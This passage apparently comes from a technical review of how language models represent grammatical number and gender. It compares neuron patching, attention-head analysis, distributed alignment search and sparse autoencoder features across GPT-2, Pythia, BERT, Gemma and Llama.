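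Mueller and colleagues tested groups of neurons directly, adding them in order of their individual effects. In XGLM, the strongest 4.5% of neurons were enough to match the total effect in simple sentences, and the effect peaked when the strongest 16.5% were included. When a singular relative clause separated the subject from the verb, almost every added group increased the effect, so the information seemed to be spread over most of the neurons. This suggests the opposite of what Finlayson and colleagues proposed, though in a different model.

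In GPT-2 medium, matching the total effect in simple sentences took 17.5% of the 25,600 neurons. But the 1,024 embedding neurons at the subject, 4% of the total, are always enough to match it, as they were for occupations. When the verb directly follows the subject, replacing the entire top layer at the subject would also be enough. The 17.5% therefore reflects the ranking, which considers each neuron alone, more than how many neurons are needed.

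In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used sentences like "The keys to the cabinet" to find a circuit of 18 MLP neurons and one attention head in the 16-layer Pythia-1B, then tested it on other structures. Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb in the original sentences and 67% in simple ones. Replacing them with activations from the sentence with the other subject reproduced 83% of the effect of changing the subject in the original sentences and 78% in simple ones.

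Most of this circuit's influence therefore carries over to adjacent subjects, which favours a shared mechanism. However, the model's preference is much stronger in simple sentences, with average log odds of 6.49 compared with 3.48 in the others. After ablation, about 2.1 remains in simple sentences but only 0.8 in the others. This suggests that something outside the circuit contributes more when the subject and verb are adjacent, perhaps a direct route that needs no transfer between tokens. The estimate is rough because the simple test had only 32 sentence pairs.

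Yao and colleagues also report that the circuit failed when they added an adverb to the end of the prompt. In GPT-2, sentences with adverbs and sentences with prepositional phrases had the same pattern across layers. If the same is true of Pythia-1B, two structures can share a pattern without depending on the same components.

There is some evidence of units that affect agreement only when other words separate the verb from its subject. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) reports one such unit, a sparse autoencoder feature that Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, uses to produce plural verbs. The feature could belong to a second mechanism, or it could be an extra step that moves the number from one token to another before a shared mechanism chooses the verb. A transformer cannot avoid that extra step, and the layer patterns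 do not require a second mechanism to explain them.

### Do different structures use the same neurons?

If agreement has a common mechanism, the same neurons should matter in different sentences. Finlayson and colleagues took the top 5% of neurons in each layer and calculated how many each pair of sentence structures shared. Two random sets of this size would share about 5% of their members. They also compared these overlaps with a prediction based on linguistic features, such as the distance between subject and verb and the presence of an attractor.

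The match was closest in layer 21 of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers, where structures that a linguist would call similar tended to share more neurons. In Transformer-XL, overlap was higher overall, but simple sentences shared more neurons with attractor sentences than with the other structure that puts the subject next to the verb. This is hard to reconcile with a separate mechanism for adjacent subjects.

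XLNet presents the opposite puzzle. It shows one pattern across layers, which suggests a single mechanism that should use much the same neurons for every structure. But the neurons involved overlapped less between structures than in the other models, a mismatch that Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge.

The comparison also somewhat overstates how well the models match the prediction based on linguistic similarity. For each model, the researchers chose the layer that fitted the prediction best. They had also doubled the weight of distance in the prediction, because their first version made agreement within a relative clause look too similar to agreement across a phrase.

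*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study of seven newer models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, the researchers selected the 1% of hidden-state neurons whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Different tests of subject-verb agreement shared 40% of these neurons on average.

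Subject-verb agreement also shared neurons with other kinds of agreement, such as "these books" and "the girl saw herself". The different kinds overlapped by 15% to 23%, compared with 6% to 8% between agreement and other grammar. However, the agreement neurons also overlapped by 13% with neurons that responded to a change of noun or verb with no grammatical error. That is close to 15%, so some of the sharing may not be specific to agreement.

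These neurons also differ in kind from those of Finlayson and colleagues, because Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected neurons that react to an error already in the sentence. Such neurons may not be the ones that choose the verb. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues set them to zero, the accuracy of the models' judgments fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points over all 67 phenomena, compared with 1.7 for random neurons. The average drop ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek-LLM-7B to 20.9 in Gemma-3-4B, so the same selection method finds important neurons in some models and mostly unimportant ones in others.

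### Do larger models spread agreement over more neurons?

In larger GPT-2 models, the highest average effect in any layer was lower, and the effects were spread over more layers. Finlayson and colleagues concluded that small models concentrate their knowledge of agreement in fewer, stronger neurons.

Their selection method may exaggerate this trend. The top 5% of a layer is 38 neurons in GPT-2 small and 80 in GPT-2 xl. If exactly 38 neurons mattered in both, with equal effects, the average for GPT-2 xl would be less than half as high because it would include 42 neurons with no effect. This can't explain a difference between DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2 small, whose layers have the same width.

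A large model doesn't necessarily need many units for agreement, either. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of Llama-3.1-8B's preference for the correct verb, averaged over four sentence structures. They searched for a separate circuit for each structure, so the sets of neurons may differ. When they used the coordinates of the MLP outputs instead, the circuits were about 100 times as large. The number of units that agreement seems to require therefore depends heavily on what one counts as a neuron.

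### The missing attention heads

Finlayson and colleagues also searched GPT-2 small for attention heads that carry the subject's number to a verb separated from it, but found no consistent pattern. Positive and negative effects nearly cancelled, and they suspected that much of what they measured was noise. Head 11-11 had the most consistently positive effect, but it was usually small. Head 10-9 had a negative effect in most structures that separate the subject from the verb.

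The method may be the reason. Vig and colleagues had patched only attention weights, and the later study built on their approach. That can work for pronouns, because changing "she" to "he" can redirect a head from one noun to another. But changing "key" to "keys" leaves the subject in the same place, so a head could attend to it equally strongly in both cases and still copy a different value vector, which contains the number. Patching only the weights would then have no effect.

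Finlayson and colleagues also set each head to zero, which gave more consistent results. Zeroing head 0-10 had a large effect in every structure. That head always attended to the second word of the prompt, while head 2-8 always attended to the fifth, and the researchers inferred that the early heads rely on position rather than grammar. This is hard to judge from the templates, because the second word is the subject in five of the six structures, and the fifth word is the subject in "The friend that the lawyers".

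Later studies that patched the outputs of attention heads did find some that matter for agreement. Yao and colleagues report that setting a single layer-13 head in Pythia-1B to its average output removed 67% of the model's preference for the correct verb when a prepositional phrase separated the subject and verb. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) describes a head in Gemma 2B that writes the subject's number along one direction, which later MLP neurons use to promote singular or plural verbs. The failure to find such heads in GPT-2 small is therefore weak evidence that attention heads play no specific part in agreement.

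## Is a single neuron the right unit to study?

Reproducing agreement took about 200 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and about 4,480 hidden-state neurons in GPT-2 medium, a far smaller model. The tests differed, but much of the gap probably comes from the choice of unit. Neurons are convenient to study because the model already contains them, but training doesn't require each one to represent a single property that people can name.

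### Neurons with several meanings

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. Solinsky and Pakhomov cite examples from an image classifier, where one neuron responded to lipstick and wild boars and another to hedge mazes and toy-sized terriers.

Single neurons in language models can also respond to more than one feature. Arora, Wu and colleagues examined the MLP neurons that mattered most in Llama-3.1-8B for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars have". One neuron in layer 30 takes positive values at the end of English phrases joined by "and", such as "Chen and Sandino", and negative values on plural verbs and nouns in other languages. Setting the neuron to zero would remove both signals.

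Conversely, many neurons sometimes represent one property together. Both probably happen because the residual stream has too few coordinates to give each property its own. GPT-2 small has 768, and text has far more properties worth tracking. A model can represent more properties by giving each one a direction, meaning a particular combination of coordinates, and letting the directions overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few properties are present at once.

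### Rotating the residual stream

Even a model with plenty of space has no need to line up its properties with its coordinates. Imagine a residual stream with only two coordinates, where the first is 1 for plural and −1 for singular, and the second is 1 for female and −1 for male. Now rotate every vector by 45 degrees, so that (p, f) becomes

x = (p − f)/√2, y = (p + f)/√2

| Word | p (number) | f (gender) | x | y |
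|---|---|---|---|---|
| sisters | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| brothers | 1 | −1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| sister | −1 | 1 | −1.41 | 0 |
| brother | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |

After the rotation, x is high for "brothers", low for "sister" and zero for the other two words. The neuron x is now polysemantic, and number depends on both coordinates.

Rotating the residual stream need not change the model's output. If R is the rotation and the next component multiplies the vector h by a matrix W, one can replace W with WRᵀ. Then (WRᵀ)(Rh) = Wh, so the result is the same. Normalisation complicates this a little in a real transformer, and training may still favour some coordinates over others, but the architecture gives little reason to expect a coordinate of the residual stream to mean anything by itself.

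Patching single coordinates can therefore give odd results. Suppose a researcher runs the rotated model on "sister" and tries to make it plural by patching in the value of x from "sisters". The vector becomes (0, 0), which is halfway between singular and plural and also halfway between female and male, so the patch has erased both number and gender.

Vig and colleagues and Finlayson and colleagues patched hidden-state neurons. The effects they found are real, but the number of neurons needed to produce them depends partly on the coordinates the model happened to learn. A copy of GPT-2 with rotated hidden states could behave identically and give a different count.

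### Why MLP neurons have a stronger claim

The same trick fails inside a feed-forward block, because the activation function acts on each number separately. For example, a function that sets negative numbers to zero turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so rotating these neurons changes what the model does.

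Researchers call such a set of coordinates a privileged basis. It makes a model more likely to use single neurons for single properties but does not guarantee this, and Solinsky and Pakhomov stress that polysemantic neurons remain.

Arora, Wu and colleagues offer this as the reason their agreement circuits were much smaller with MLP neurons than with the coordinates of the MLP blocks' outputs. The output is the neurons' activations multiplied by a matrix, so both carry the same contribution to the residual stream, expressed in different coordinates. The team found a similar gap in Gemma-2-2B.

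### Searching for a set of neurons

One alternative to testing neurons singly is to search for a small group that works together. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, did this in the 1,300-unit LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues had studied. The network has about 118 billion possible sets of four units, so they let an optimiser choose. If h is the network's hidden state at a word, the altered state is

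ĥ = (1 − m) ⊙ h + m ⊙ b

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The mask m has a 1 for each unit to replace and a 0 for every other unit, and b holds the replacement values. The optimiser learns both. It tries to minimise the probability of the word the model preferred, such as "greets", divided by that of the alternative, "greet", while a penalty keeps the number of replaced units small. During training the mask can take values between 0 and 1, because gradient methods cannot handle a sudden jump, and afterwards each entry becomes 0 or 1.

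For gender, they used the occupation templates of Vig and colleagues. The last column shows how often the intervention reversed the model's choice.

| Task | Where the units change | Units (average) | Choices reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | At the subject | 5.0 | 88.8% |
| Number | At every word | 3.3 | 99.3% |
| Gender | At the occupation | 5.7 | 95.8% |
| Gender | At every word | 3.3 | 100% |

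When the search for number units changed activations at every word, it selected unit 776 in all 25 runs and unit 988 in 44% of them. Lakretz and colleagues had already found these two long-distance units. The search also selected units 79 and 498 in every run, though ablating units one at a time had missed them. When it changed activations only at the subject, it never selected 776 or 988. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the units selected in this case set up a memory that other units then hold. None of the number units appeared among the gender units.

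The learned replacement values are often −1 or 1, the extremes of what a unit in this network can produce. The results therefore show that a few units can control the choice, but not that the network normally makes the choice through them alone. De Cao and colleagues conclude that the units have no other discernible role, because a penalty on changes to the model's other predictions made little difference. But they measured those changes on the same template sentences, so they would have missed any role the units have only in other kinds of text.

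The small numbers of units found in LSTMs may not carry over to transformers either. An LSTM's gates act on each unit separately, so its units form a privileged basis, but a transformer's residual stream has no such basis.

### Patching along a direction

If number lies along a direction, a researcher can patch the direction instead of a neuron. Let h_b be the vector from the prompt being run, h_s the vector from the other prompt, and a a direction of length 1. The patched vector is

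h′ = h_b + (a · h_s − a · h_b) a

In the rotated example, number lies along a = (0.71, 0.71). The value of a · h_b is −1 for "sister" and the value of a · h_s is 1 for "sisters", so the patch adds 2a, or (1.41, 1.41), to (−1.41, 0). The result is (0, 1.41), the vector for "sisters", so the patch has changed number without changing gender.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a direction by training. It starts with a random direction a, patches many pairs of prompts, and adjusts a to make the word that fits the other prompt more likely, without changing the model's weights. The trained rotation that Trinley and colleagues used for pronouns applies the same idea to several directions at once. Methods that need less compute take the direction from a linear probe, or subtract the average vector for singular subjects from the average for plural ones.

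*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compares seven ways of finding a direction in Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Its 29 tasks include subject-verb agreement across a prepositional phrase and a new gender agreement task. The researchers trained each method on 400 examples and tested it on 100 others. They measured how far a patch moved the log odds towards the word that fits the other prompt, using the best word position in each layer and averaging over layers and tasks.

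They also ran control tasks, based on Hewitt and Liang's test for probes, to see whether a method could make the model produce an arbitrary pairing of inputs and outputs. The selectivity score adjusts for the method's success on these tasks.

| | Pythia-70M | Pythia-1B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Effect:** DAS | 7.60 | 10.74 | 9.95 |
| Linear probe | 2.70 | 3.66 | 3.42 |
| Difference of averages | 2.12 | 3.17 | 2.91 |
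| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| **Selectivity:** DAS | 2.87 | 3.34 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 2.86 | 4.24 | 3.79 |
| Difference of averages | 2.15 | 3.09 | 2.85 |

DAS had the largest effect. In Pythia-1B, its average effect of 10.74 corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 46,000, compared with about 39 for the probe. But much of this advantage comes from DAS's powerful training. The probe was more selective than DAS from Pythia-160M upwards, and in the three largest models, even the difference of averages was more selective than DAS. A large effect from DAS is therefore poor evidence that the model stores the property along that direction, though researchers still dispute this.

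*CausalGym* did not test single neurons, but it found that a random direction had a near-zero effect. An ordinary coordinate of the residual stream would probably have a similar effect, though the best coordinate could have a considerably larger one.

DAS can also overfit to the words it was trained on. When Kumon and Yanaka (2026) tested it on entirely new vocabulary in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, its results fluctuated, while those of ordinary activation patching, which needs no training, were consistent. The test sentences involved question words and words like "any", so the finding may not apply to number and gender.

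### Sparse autoencoder features

DAS needs a researcher to name the property in advance and to write pairs of prompts that differ in it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions without being told what to find. It is a small network trained to rebuild a model's internal vectors out of a few ingredients at a time. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result as

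x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

where x is the model's vector, each vᵢ is the direction of one feature, fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is, b is a constant vector and ε(x) is the part the SAE fails to rebuild. The training minimises the size of that error plus a penalty on the sum of the activations:

loss = ‖x̂ − x‖ + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

Here x̂ is the rebuilt vector and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the SAE could copy each coordinate of x into its own feature and leave the other features unused. Some SAEs instead enforce sparsity by keeping only the k most active features and setting the others to zero.

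Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention outputs, feed-forward outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, using about 2 billion tokens and 64 times as many features as the vectors have coordinates. To patch a feature, one replaces fᵢ with its value from the other prompt and leaves everything else, including the error, unchanged. This moves x along vᵢ, much as a DAS patch moves it along a, but SAE training fits vᵢ to reconstruct vectors, without regard to which verb the model predicts.

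### How many units does agreement need?

Marks and colleagues adapted four sentence structures from Finlayson and colleagues and built circuits from the features with the largest estimated effects. They set everything outside a circuit to its average and measured faithfulness from layer 2 onwards. On average, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of Pythia-70M's preference for the correct verb, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for half. Destroying the preference in the full model required removing only a few features, compared with hundreds of neurons.

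These figures make features look better than they are. The circuits can include the SAE errors, and a single error term counts as one unit even though it is an entire vector. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that leaving out the residual stream's errors severely disrupted the model. The average also hides differences between structures. For agreement across a relative clause, a circuit of 86 units had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

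The comparison is also biased against neurons, because Marks and colleagues counted any coordinate of a component's vector as a neuron, and most of those coordinates have no activation function to give them meaning. Arora, Wu and colleagues reran the test on Llama-3.1-8B with MLP neurons, using the same benchmark and building on the same code. This closed most of the gap with SAE features. Replacing integrated gradients with RelP closed the rest. RelP treats the model's non-linear factors, such as the attention weights, as constants for a given prompt, so it needs only one backward pass. Removing the 200 or so neurons in the resulting circuit eliminated almost all of the preference.

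This is good evidence that SAE features have no general advantage in circuit size. But the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism, because each of these circuits contains only one kind of unit and the attention heads kept running. The studies also used very different models, and MLP neurons might do worse in Pythia-70M.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, also casts doubt on the advantage of SAEs. It tests how well each method finds the part of a model's vector that carries a given variable. DAS did best, though it had the advantage of being trained on the kind of intervention that the benchmark scores. SAE features did no better than plain coordinates of the vector. The four tasks cover the "John and Mary" sentences, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. None concerns agreement or gender, so the result is only indirect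 evidence about which units to use in studying gender and number.

### Removing gender from a classifier

Features can be useful even if they don't make circuits smaller, because people may understand them better. Marks and colleagues asked people to rate the interpretability of individual neurons and features from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen neurons scored 32.6 on average and random features 52.8. Among those most important for agreement across a relative clause, neurons scored 30.2 and features 62.3. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, and they often missed grammatical patterns such as "plural nouns" because they were looking for topics.

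In a second experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Pythia-70M's vectors to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender, and it largely did. On a balanced test set, its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9% of the time.

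They then found the 67 features that mattered most to the classifier and inspected each by hand. They set 55 to zero because they judged them irrelevant to profession. Many of these detected gendered pronouns or names. They kept features such as one for nursing-related words.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
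| 55 features removed by hand | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

"Worst group" is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups, one of which is male nurses. Although the classifier was retrained on the original, one-sided data, it came close to one trained on balanced data.

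Marks and colleagues could not repeat the procedure with neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. They instead removed the 55 neurons most responsible for detecting gender, which they chose using the balanced data. This gave neurons an advantage, but the result was still much worse. However, these "neurons" were again coordinates of any kind, not only MLP neurons, and removing 55 coordinates takes away less than removing 55 directions if each direction combines many coordinates. Nobody has shown that MLP neurons chosen in the same way would do as badly. The experiment also removed a classifier's reliance on explicit signs of gender, such as "she" in a biography, which is different from removing a language model's association between "nurse" and "she".

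### The case for neurons

Neurons are already part of the model, but an SAE must be trained for each model, which takes a large amount of computation. Following a property through a model's training would require training more SAEs at different stages. Neurons also leave no error term, whereas the SAEs for Pythia-70M failed to account for 1% to 15% of the variation in the activation vectors. Like neurons, SAE features can be hard to interpret, because one concept can split into several features.

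Some neurons can be interpreted on their own. Arora, Wu and colleagues describe an MLP neuron in layer 17 of Llama-3.1-8B whose activation is positive on plural nouns in several languages. They also looked for neurons involved in predicting a user's gender. In one prompt, the user mentions lifting heavy weights at the gym and asks for an imaginary Wikipedia profile, and the model fills in the gender as "Male". A neuron in layer 24 contributed more to the answer in every male example than in any other example, with an average share of 5.2% in the male examples and 1.0% in the others. These shares are gradient-based estimates on a small, artificial task, so the neuron is a candidate whose role still needs to be tested by patching.

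But readable neurons are easy to mislabel. An automatic description of the layer-17 neuron links plural endings to its negative values, while the researchers concluded the opposite from the examples. Arora, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Finding neurons for a grammatical property doesn't guarantee that editing them will control it. In 2021, Geva and colleagues proposed that a feed-forward block works like a memory, in which some neurons detect a pattern and the block's second matrix then changes the probabilities of the next word. Dai and colleagues extended this idea to facts such as "Canada's capital is Ottawa" and called the neurons involved "knowledge neurons". Niu and colleagues used the same approach to find neurons for grammatical phenomena in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to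 do with Knowledge?* (2024), but editing those neurons had only a weak effect.

The contrast with the LSTM, where changing about five units reversed the verb's number in 89% of cases, is smaller than it looks. De Cao and colleagues selected those units because changing them had this effect, and they set the new values by optimisation. A method that only ranks neurons by importance will always return a top few, even when the model's output depends mostly on the rest.

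## How does the subject's number reach the verb?

After "The men in the park", a language model has to assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is". It makes that prediction at "park", three tokens after "men", the word that determines the verb's number. The information probably reaches the verb in three stages. Something in the vector at "men" marks the word as plural, an attention head copies that mark to "park", and later components raise the scores of plural verbs. Researchers have tested each stage by intervention in at least one model, but they have not explained how the head identifies "men" as the subject.

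### From the noun to the last token

The first stage cannot rely on spelling. Solinsky and Pakhomov point out that a model such as Pythia-70M usually has one token for a common singular noun and an unrelated token for its plural, so it has to learn the number of each token separately. The embedding can already encode number for most nouns, but the model has to work out the number of a word like "deer" from context.

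Yao and colleagues tested the most complete version of the route, in Pythia-1B. Of the 18 MLP neurons in their circuit, ten act at the subject, in layers 1 to 12, and eight act at the last token, in layers 14 and 15. Attention head 7 in layer 13 connects the two groups. To test whether a neuron at the subject works through this head, they changed the neuron and measured the effect on the verb. They then repeated the change while holding fixed the value that the head reads from the subject. Any part of the effect that disappeared must have passed through the head.

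The head's value vector has 256 numbers, but a single direction carries nearly all of the agreement signal. When Yao and colleagues swapped only the component along that direction, they reproduced 71% of the effect of changing the subject, compared with 68% when they swapped the whole head. Swapping the rest of the vector had almost no effect on the verb.

The origin of the mark is less certain. The circuit does not include the layer 0 feed-forward block, because ablating it at the subject damages the model's output in general. Yao and colleagues suggest that this block constructs the number feature, but the ablation is weak evidence for this because the damage is not specific to number.

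*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* found a similar final stage in Gemma 2B. Patching showed that one head in layer 13 had the largest effect at the last token. In that layer's feed-forward block, neuron 2069 accounted for most of the block's contribution to the choice of verb. Positive values of this neuron raise the scores of "are" and "were", and negative values raise those of "is" and "has". The evidence that the neuron reads from the head comes from a calculation rather than patching, in which the dot product of the head's output with the neuron's input weights is positive after plural subjects and negative after singular ones.

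None of this explains why the head reads from "men" rather than "park". Solinsky and Pakhomov expected to find a shared "subject" feature in the query at the last token and the key at the noun. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on these vectors and removed 1,024 query features one at a time from an important head in Pythia-70M. About 11.0% of the removals cut the link between noun and verb by more than half, but so did 11.6% of removals along random directions. The features did not help explain attention, so the researchers abandoned that part of the analysis.

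The route also changes during training. After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, Pythia-1B chose the right verb for both members of 99% of test pairs, and two heads in layer 15 carried most of the number information. By step 18,000, the layer-13 head had become the most important, and many of the same neurons now worked through it. In the finished model, one of the older heads and some neurons at the preposition still carry part of the signal. Yao and colleagues also followed ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410M, and in every run the set of three most important heads changed between step 2,000 and the end. Different heads can therefore carry the number information, even within one model.

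### Reversing number in BERT

If number lies along a few directions, moving a vector to the opposite side along them should switch the verb between singular and plural. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, tested this on BERT-base. Their sentences had a relative clause between the subject and a hidden "is" or "are", as in "The author that the teachers admire [MASK] happy".

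They found the directions at the subject by the same repeated probing that Lasri and colleagues had used to erase number from BERT. Instead of only erasing number, they changed each vector h to

h̃ = h − α Σⱼ λⱼ bⱼ

where b₁ to bₖ are the directions and λⱼ is the component of h along bⱼ. With α = 1, the formula erases number. With α = 2, it reflects the vector to the same distance on the other side.

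BERT chose the correct verb 91.7% of the time when its vectors were left unchanged. Changing the vectors of every word at layer 8 made it choose the wrong verb 84.6% of the time. This is much stronger evidence that BERT uses these directions than erasing number could provide, because erasure could at most have reduced the model to guessing. Changing only the subject's vector at layer 8 lowered accuracy to 57.5%.

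The gap between those two results depends on what else in the sentence indicates number. In "The author that the teachers admire", only "author" shows that the subject is singular. In such sentences, changing the subject alone in any layer up to layer 6 brought accuracy close to zero. In "The author that admires the teachers", the verb "admires" also shows that the subject is singular. Changing the subject had no effect in these sentences, either alone or together with "admires". By the middle layers, BERT seems to have spread the number over other positions as well.

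In layers 10 to 12, the directions learned at the subject no longer affected the verb. Hao and Linzen then learned new directions from vectors at the verb's position, and using them to change the vector there at layer 12 lowered accuracy to 7.6%. By then the subject's number had reached the position where BERT predicts the verb, which agrees with what Lasri and colleagues found by erasure.

Hao and Linzen conclude that the linear encoding fully determines the verb. However, their reported results use eight directions and α = 5, the strongest setting they tried. At that setting, each component reverses sign and becomes four times as large, going from λ to −4λ. These directions can therefore control the verb, but such a large change might have overwhelmed a weaker signal elsewhere. There is good evidence that the directions are specific to number. Applying the same change to words other than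 nouns and verbs left BERT's predictions for those words intact, while changing eight random directions multiplied its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by about 53.

### A verb-conjugation circuit in GPT-2

The evidence for GPT-2 small is much weaker. Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, searched for the attention heads that make the model prefer "walks" after "Alice" and "walk" after "Alice and Bob". Africa ranked the 144 heads by the effect of patching each one, then greedily added heads to the circuit. To test a circuit, Africa replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's output on a randomly chosen prompt.

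The base circuit has 12 heads in seven layers. For each harder kind of prompt, Africa added more heads to it.

| Prompts | Heads | Circuit's accuracy | Full model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base ("Alice") | 12 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Plural ("Alice and Bob") | 23 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Pronoun ("She") | 22 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Negation ("Alice does not") | 29 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Past tense | 55 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
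| Opening adverb ("Surprisingly, Alice") | 82 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Irregular verb | 97 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| All combined | 125 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The base circuit recovers 93% of the full model's accuracy, but random guessing would already give an accuracy of 0.5. The base circuit recovers 75% of the full model's advantage over guessing, and the plural circuit recovers only 8%.

The base prompts are also a poor test of agreement. They all have singular subjects, so a circuit that always predicted "walks" would be right every time. And since "Alice" is the last token, no information has to move between tokens. In "Alice and Bob", the model has to combine information from several positions, and the circuit barely beats chance there. Two of the other settings do not test agreement with the subject, because "walked" and "does not walk" have the same main verb form whether the subject is singular or plural.

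Head 7 of layer 11 had the largest effect. The five heads that appeared in every circuit were heads 4, 6 and 7 of layer 11 and heads 4 and 8 of layer 0. Africa describes some of the base circuit's heads as anchoring the verb to the subject and others as scanning the sentence broadly, but based these descriptions on attention maps for four short sentences and did not test them with interventions. Africa acknowledges that many of the heads may simply attend to the first token. The search also left out the feed-forward blocks, which contain most of the units that Yao and colleagues found in Pythia-1B.

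### Hundreds of verbs in Pythia-70M

Solinsky and Pakhomov studied a smaller model in more detail. They trained SAEs on the outputs of every attention layer and feed-forward block in the six-layer Pythia-70M, and on its embeddings and output vectors. They name each feature by its layer, component and number, so 4:attn:429 is feature 429 of the attention output in layer 4 (counting from 0).

Most studies of agreement compare one or a few pairs of verbs. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that this was misleading, because a feature that favours "are" over "is" may have to do with a tense that uses those words, so they measured 367 pairs at once. For each pair, they took the logarithm of the ratio of the singular form's probability to the plural form's. They gave less weight to verbs that were unlikely after the prompt, because those verbs are noisy. For example, after "The dogs that the cat sees",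 Pythia-70M gives "shoots" a higher probability (0.00007) than the correct "shoot" (0.00005), although it usually gets likely verbs right. The score also discounts patches that make verbs in general more or less likely.

To count as part of the mechanism, a feature had to take clearly different values after singular and plural subjects, and patching it had to change the verb. Both tests are necessary. For example, setting feature 4:mlp:961 to a high value at the last token strongly promotes plural verbs. But in prompts like "The man that the dogs see", its normal value follows the number of "dogs" rather than "man", so it can't be what makes the verb agree with its subject.

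The features that passed formed routes of different lengths. In "The man that the dogs", the next verb agrees with "dogs", which is already the last token, so the model doesn't need attention to move the noun's number there. When other words follow the subject, one route goes directly from the noun to the last token. In sentences with a relative clause, setting the plural-noun feature 0:mlp:134 to its value for a singular subject moved a plural-verb feature in the last layer 75% of the way to its own value for a singular subject. One attention head carried more than half of this effect.

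A longer route passes through the token after the noun, such as "in" after "men". In layer 2, one feature at that token is highly active after plural nouns and promotes 4:attn:429, which promotes plural verbs. Another is highly active after singular nouns and suppresses 4:attn:429. A plural noun therefore promotes plural verbs partly by removing this suppression. Gemma 2B may also use intermediate words, since patching showed that "that" and the verb after it carried the subject's number in the middle layers.

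### One mechanism with an extra step

According to Solinsky and Pakhomov, Pythia-70M uses the feature 4:attn:429 to choose a plural verb only when words separate the verb from its subject. The feature could belong to the long-distance mechanism that Finlayson and colleagues proposed in 2021 to explain the two patterns they found across layers, or it could be an extra step before a shared mechanism.

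The rest of the circuit suggests a shared mechanism, since the adjacent and separated cases both end in the same two output features, one for singular verbs and one for plural verbs. The cases differ mainly in how the number reaches those output features, although a few features in layer 4 promote verbs only in the adjacent case. Nobody has traced these features in GPT-2, so it may work differently.

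The transfer can also cause errors. After a plural subject, Pythia-70M copies the feature 4:attn:429 to every later token in the relative clause, not just to the one before the verb. In "The boys that the mother", the next verb should agree with "mother", right before it, but the feature is still active from "boys" and pushes the model towards a plural verb. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed the feature from the last token, the model's preference for singular verbs increased.

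### Is singular a value, or the absence of plural?

Solinsky and Pakhomov argue that all three models they studied mostly use a code that adds a signal for plural and treats any noun without it as singular. Linguists call this kind of contrast privative, and they call the member that carries the signal, here the plural, marked. A model could instead represent number with two values, one for singular and one for plural.

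They measured how much a single feature at the noun can do in each direction. Let B be the model's preference for singular verbs, and let B_sg and B_pl be its values after a singular and a plural subject. If B_pl[f_sg] is the preference when a plural subject's feature f takes its singular value, and B_sg[f_pl] the reverse, then

effect of removing plural = (B_pl[f_sg] − B_pl) / (B_sg − B_pl)

effect of adding plural = (B_sg[f_pl] − B_sg) / (B_pl − B_sg)

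A score of 1 means that changing one feature has the same effect as changing the noun. The table gives the strongest embedding feature in each model. In every model, this feature was high on plural nouns.

| Model | Between subject and verb | Removing plural | Adding plural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | relative clause | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Pythia-70M | prepositional phrase | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Pythia-70M | nothing | 0.74 | 0.19 |
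| Gemma-2-2b | relative clause | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-2b | prepositional phrase | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2-2b | nothing | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | relative clause | 0.46 | 0.69 |
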